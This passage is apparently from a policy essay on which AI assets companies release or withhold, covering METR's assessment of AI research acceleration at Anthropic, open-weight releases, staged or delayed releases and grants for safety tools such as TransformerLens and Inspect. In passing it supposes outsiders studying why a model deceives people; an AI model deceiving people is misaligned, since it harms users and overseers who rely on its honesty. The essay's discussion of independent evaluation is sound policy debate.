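Anthropic has released some kinds of assets and withheld others. In 2025 it published its circuit-tracing library for anyone to use on open models, but it does not publish the weights of its own leading models. In 2026 it let METR study how far AI was speeding up the company's research, then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

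METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on removed evidence. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is credible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be worth far more to a competitor than a free training library. But the company also benefits commercially from keeping such methods secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Naam, by contrast, could check the forecasts against OpenAI and Google's figures on their internal use of AI.

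Companies' policies on releasing model weights vary more. Google publishes small models and keeps its largest ones closed, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many of theirs. These releases limit what any one company can achieve by withholding a model, because a user who is refused one model can often download another that is nearly as good.

Governments have focused on chips, testing and access, and largely left ordinary AI software alone. Their measures include US limits on chip exports to China, public funding for the NDIF service and Inspect, and the European Union's call for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Only the EU measure addresses access to closed models, which outsiders find hardest to study.

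### Publishing, waiting or paying for safety tools

The case for releasing ordinary software openly is very strong. Large laboratories can build or buy what they need, so publication gives them little, while a student or a small safety group may have no other source. Open weights give outsiders a capable model whose internals they can examine, which they could not produce themselves. Anyone who wants independent checks on AI companies has a good reason to support both open software and open weights.

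But Habibi's results complicate the case for open weights. If LLaMA's release caused a lasting increase in research, it probably sped up work on capabilities as well as safety, and most language-model researchers were not working on safety in 2023. Developers also cannot withdraw published weights if they discover a dangerous ability six months later.

The permanence of an open release is the best argument for waiting, since a company can publish a closed model later. Delay also slows diffusion, which gives society more time to build the defences that Pilz and colleagues discuss. A developer can also proceed in stages. Meta first released LLaMA for research only, then released LLaMA 2 in July 2023 with a licence that allowed commercial use.

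Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time. Outside researchers cannot prepare for a model they have never seen. Early access for independent evaluators would help, but evaluators already complain of too little time and information. A rival may also publish a similar model first. A delay is easiest to defend when the developer says in advance what it will test, who else may test the model and what result would lead to release. Delaying software is harder to defend because AI agents may make the secrecy useless within weeks.

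Funders can support safety tools without deciding whether to hold back capability tools. Yue and Nagle's results suggest why safety tools need deliberate funding. Chip makers improved PyTorch because better software helps sell chips, but no comparable industry profits when an outsider finds out why a model deceives people. A grant for safety tools is therefore more likely than a grant for another training library to pay for something that would not otherwise exist. The grants can be small, since one person began TransformerLens and volunteers wrote many of the tests for Inspect.

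Interpretability tools can also advance capabilities, as when Goodfire used probes to train a model as well as to inspect it. A more practical objection is that funding code adds less than it used to, because a leading model can now write a simple interpretability tool for a few dollars. Funders could instead pay for what AI cannot yet supply cheaply: people who can design useful tests, chips for outsiders to run large open models, and staff at independent organisations who can negotiate access to closed models.
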